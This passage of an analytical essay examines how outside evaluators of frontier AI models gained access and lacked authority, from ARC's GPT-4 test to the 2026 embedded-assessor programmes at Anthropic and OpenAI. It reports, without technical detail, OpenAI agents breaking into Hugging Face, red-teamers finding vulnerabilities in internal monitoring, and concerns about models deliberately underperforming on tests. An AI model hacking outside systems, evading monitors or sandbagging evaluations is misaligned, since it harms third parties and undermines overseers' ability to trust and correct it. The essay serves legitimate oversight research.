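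ARC's test fits this reading well, since even a larger team could not have fine-tuned GPT-4 or tested its final version. HELM fits it too, because its researchers had the skills to test PaLM and Gopher but no access to them. Nathan Labenz's case shows that outside testers lacked authority. He lost his access soon after he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board.

In other cases, access was not enough. GPT-2's partners had the model itself, but their projects covered only propaganda, bias and detection. The drug-discovery researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had full access to their own software but had not thought about its misuse. By Labenz's account, most people with rare early access to GPT-4 did not know how to prompt it well. More people with the right skills and questions would have helped in all three cases.

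Formal authority was harder to supply, because only a law or the developer can give an evaluator the right to delay a release. The 2020 audit proposals had allowed for auditors with government-backed powers, but nobody had such powers over GPT-4. However, an organisation can bargain in ways that a lone volunteer cannot. Labenz's company was an OpenAI customer and wanted to keep a good relationship with it. A non-profit with its own funding can turn down bad terms, or accept them and disclose them to the public.

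### What had changed by late 2026

If poor access was the main problem, better access should have made outside work more informative. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of this. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks the risk from its models is low. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

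METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, though that doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the exchange seems to have had some effect on the company's written case. In 2022, by contrast, ARC would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish a comparable judgement about GPT-4.

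A review of this kind still starts from the company's own argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Like the audits proposed in 2020, such reviews can miss a danger that the company has not mentioned.

Testers who can explore a system for themselves are less exposed to this problem. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise would have been possible with ordinary accounts, even for fifty people.

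External evaluation also covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had not made it omit anything important to its conclusions.

OpenAI had fixed one fault of the GPT-4 test by 2025. It gave outside assessors both early versions of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The assessors still worked under a non-disclosure agreement before release and needed OpenAI's approval to publish that work. The government-funded UK AI Security Institute has also tested companies' models before release, but it has relied on the companies to provide access voluntarily.

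#### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic went further in keeping its promise. In October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

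Bargaining seems to have made a difference. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had become more open.

Anthropic's conditions also include a stricter conflict-of-interest rule than any known from 2022. Evaluators must not own part of the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Barnes still held equity in OpenAI when her team tested GPT-4, so she could not have met an equivalent rule at OpenAI.

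Evaluators who test for weapons risks work under weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of three access levels and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider, after that review, giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights.

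OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the AI research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what their project needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

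Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Critics objected that this was not what Altman had promised. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or commercial reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview. METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported these details in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

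Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to interview other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That judgement seems right, although the terms are still much better than ARC's in 2022.

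#### New limits on outside work

Greater access has made the shortage of people more obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

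Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, made a similar objection to the arrangement at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm may have an interest in more auditing, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point. Staff numbers matter much more once a company opens its records than they did when evaluators could see very little.

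Developers also have a legitimate reason for caution. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and each new evaluator gives attackers another one.

There has been less progress on authority. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. The scores measure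 written commitments rather than what companies do, so practice could be better or worse.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' newer policies sometimes still lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. There is no sign that the agreements at Anthropic or OpenAI give evaluators a vote on whether to release a model. Evaluators can publish a warning, which ARC could not do on its own in 2022, but the company still decides.

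### Whether weak models needed more testing

Outsiders may have done little testing because the models could not do much harm. Labenz thought the early version of GPT-4 was too weak to escape human control and probably safe to release. GPT-2's trouble keeping a news story consistent also supports this explanation, as does the later finding that the released GPT-4 completed only four of ARC's 12 tasks.

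But those results came from testing. Before the tests, people could only extrapolate from earlier models, and with GPT-3, better prompts had already revealed abilities that nobody had noticed for months. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that evaluations are meant to catch a surprisingly capable new model, and that there is not much point in tests that fail to do so. If developers allow outside tests only when they already expect danger, they will miss the models for which the tests are most useful.

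The value of testing depended on how likely a disaster was and whether anyone would act on the results. Suppose there was a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model could cause $100 billion of damage, near the lower end of the disasters Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. The expected loss would be $10 million. A test with a one-in-ten chance of finding the danger and getting the company to prevent it would be worth $1 million, almost four times Open Philanthropy's grant to ARC in 2022. If the chance of such damage were one in a million, the same test would be worth only $10,000. In either case, the test would prevent no damage if nobody would act on the result.

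Testing weak models also helps with forecasting. ARC's team planned to use the results for one generation of models to predict the abilities of the next, and to check the method on older models whose successors already existed. This requires results from models that are not yet dangerous.

A weak model's failures are also easier to interpret. Barnes explained that testers had little reason to fear that a model was underperforming on purpose when it had to answer without much room to reason first. A later model that writes thousands of words of hidden reasoning could recognise a test and decide to do badly. She thought GPT-4 came close to being able to reason this way if somebody explained its situation and gave it space to think, so this advantage was already shrinking.

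A sensible programme would have run a few cheap tests on every major model before 2023 and added more as the results approached a dangerous level. Not every model needed a seven-month exercise with 50 experts. For GPT-2, a short check would probably have been enough to show that it could not carry out a cyberattack. New organisations could have built such a programme, and they can still run it on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, whose weights remain in circulation. They could test Gopher, PaLM and the early versions of GPT-4 only if the developers have kept the models and are willing to share them.
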